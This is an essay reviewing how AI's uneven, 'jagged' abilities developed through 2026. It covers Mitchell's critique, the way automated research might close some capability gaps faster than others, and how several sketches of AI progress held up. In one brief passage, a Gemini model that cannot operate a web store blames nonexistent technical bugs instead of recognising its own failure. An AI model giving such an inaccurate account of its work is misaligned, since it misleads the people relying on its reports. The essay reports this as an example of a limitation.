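Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, that AI's strange, unhumanlike failures have persisted as the systems have progressed. People learn by exploring the world, acting in it and caring about what happens, while language models learn mainly by predicting text. Mitchell takes the models' odd mistakes as evidence that any internal picture of the world they have is unlike ours.

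One of her examples is a school problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this. A model that solves the problem only when such details are left out can score well on a benchmark without understanding the problem well.

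Mitchell's examples are mostly from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how common such failures are now. Kelly and colleagues' exam is a better guide because it includes the closely related versions of each question that Mitchell wants evaluators to use. The best models could answer every question at least some of the time, but not consistently. This supports Mitchell's claim that the failures persist, and suggests that when models fail on elementary questions now, it is more because they are unreliable than because they can't answer them.

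Mitchell also warns against inferring the fate of a job from scores on its tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. In a July interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she asked whether success in pure mathematics would spread to other fields or, like Deep Blue's victory at chess, lead nowhere else. The robot results count somewhat against the comparison, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while general language models now solve mathematical problems and also lead Playground's robot rankings.

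### Whether automated research will close the gaps

Many of those who expect the gaps to close are relying on AI to do the research needed to close them. Each gap it closed could also make it a better researcher.

The usual reply is that models become good at what they get to practise, and that faster research does not make real-world practice available any sooner. Suppose closing one gap takes nine months of research and three months of real-world trials. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to about four. Another gap, in business strategy, might take one month of research and two years of waiting to see which strategies worked. The same acceleration would shorten that from 25 months to about 24. Automated research could therefore close some gaps very quickly while barely speeding up progress on others, which would make AI more uneven for a while.

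The jump in robotics supports the optimists, because a general model improved at physical tasks faster than systems built for them. But models are also weak at some steps of AI research, which supports the other side. In METR's November test, none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations was useful.

### Which claims of inability have dated

In 2025 Toner could still get a laugh from an experiment in which Google's Gemini tried to sell merchandise online. Gemini could not click the right buttons, did not realise this, and blamed technical bugs. In September 2026 OpenAI released videos of GPT-6 Astra formatting legal documents in a word processor and navigating the website of the Texas motor-vehicle department. The belief that language models cannot operate ordinary software, control a robot or settle a famous open problem is now out of date. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% guessing rate also shows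 that a language model need not bluff when it doesn't know the answer.

Other claims have held up. Models without tools still do badly on visual puzzles that people find easy, and models still do not learn permanently from their work. No one has yet shown that AI can run a small business unaided.

### How each drawing has done

Pueyo was right that hollows can fill, even after a year without progress. In June, Mollick (2026) reported in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that the first Claude Fable was better than earlier models on every task he tried, as one would expect from a growing blob. But AI has not reached the last stage of Pueyo's sequence, where it covers the whole human circle.

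Fraser was right that the spikes of his star could grow much longer while simple weaknesses remained, and the contrast between mathematics and vision is the best evidence for this. But he drew the gaps as too permanent. His drawing has weak abilities barely improving, which is hard to reconcile with the robotics results.

Some abilities have shrunk, which neither drawing allows for. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' coding index, largely because it more often left key facts out of its answers. Mowshowitz had thought that models no longer had trouble understanding what users want, until the problem returned with GPT-6.2 Astra.

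Moravec's 1998 landscape has been surprisingly accurate. He put theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on a high peak, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably load a dishwasher. But he also put walking on a peak, and every model in the humanoid test walked the robot to its goal, at least in simulation. The ladder was less accurate. AI crossed much of the human range in mathematics about as fast as Bostrom's train passes through Humanville, but its other abilities did not cross that range at the same time.

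Mollick's frontier, which advances in sudden jumps and leaves new edges behind, fits the year best, but almost any mix of sudden gains and persistent gaps would have fitted it. Pueyo's and Fraser's drawings were easier to prove wrong, and results on long-term memory could still favor one over the other. If a future model earned most of the ten points for storing what it learns, one of the deepest gaps in Fraser's star would be gone. If the score stayed at zero for several more years while models kept setting records in mathematics, Pueyo's blob would be much harder to defend.
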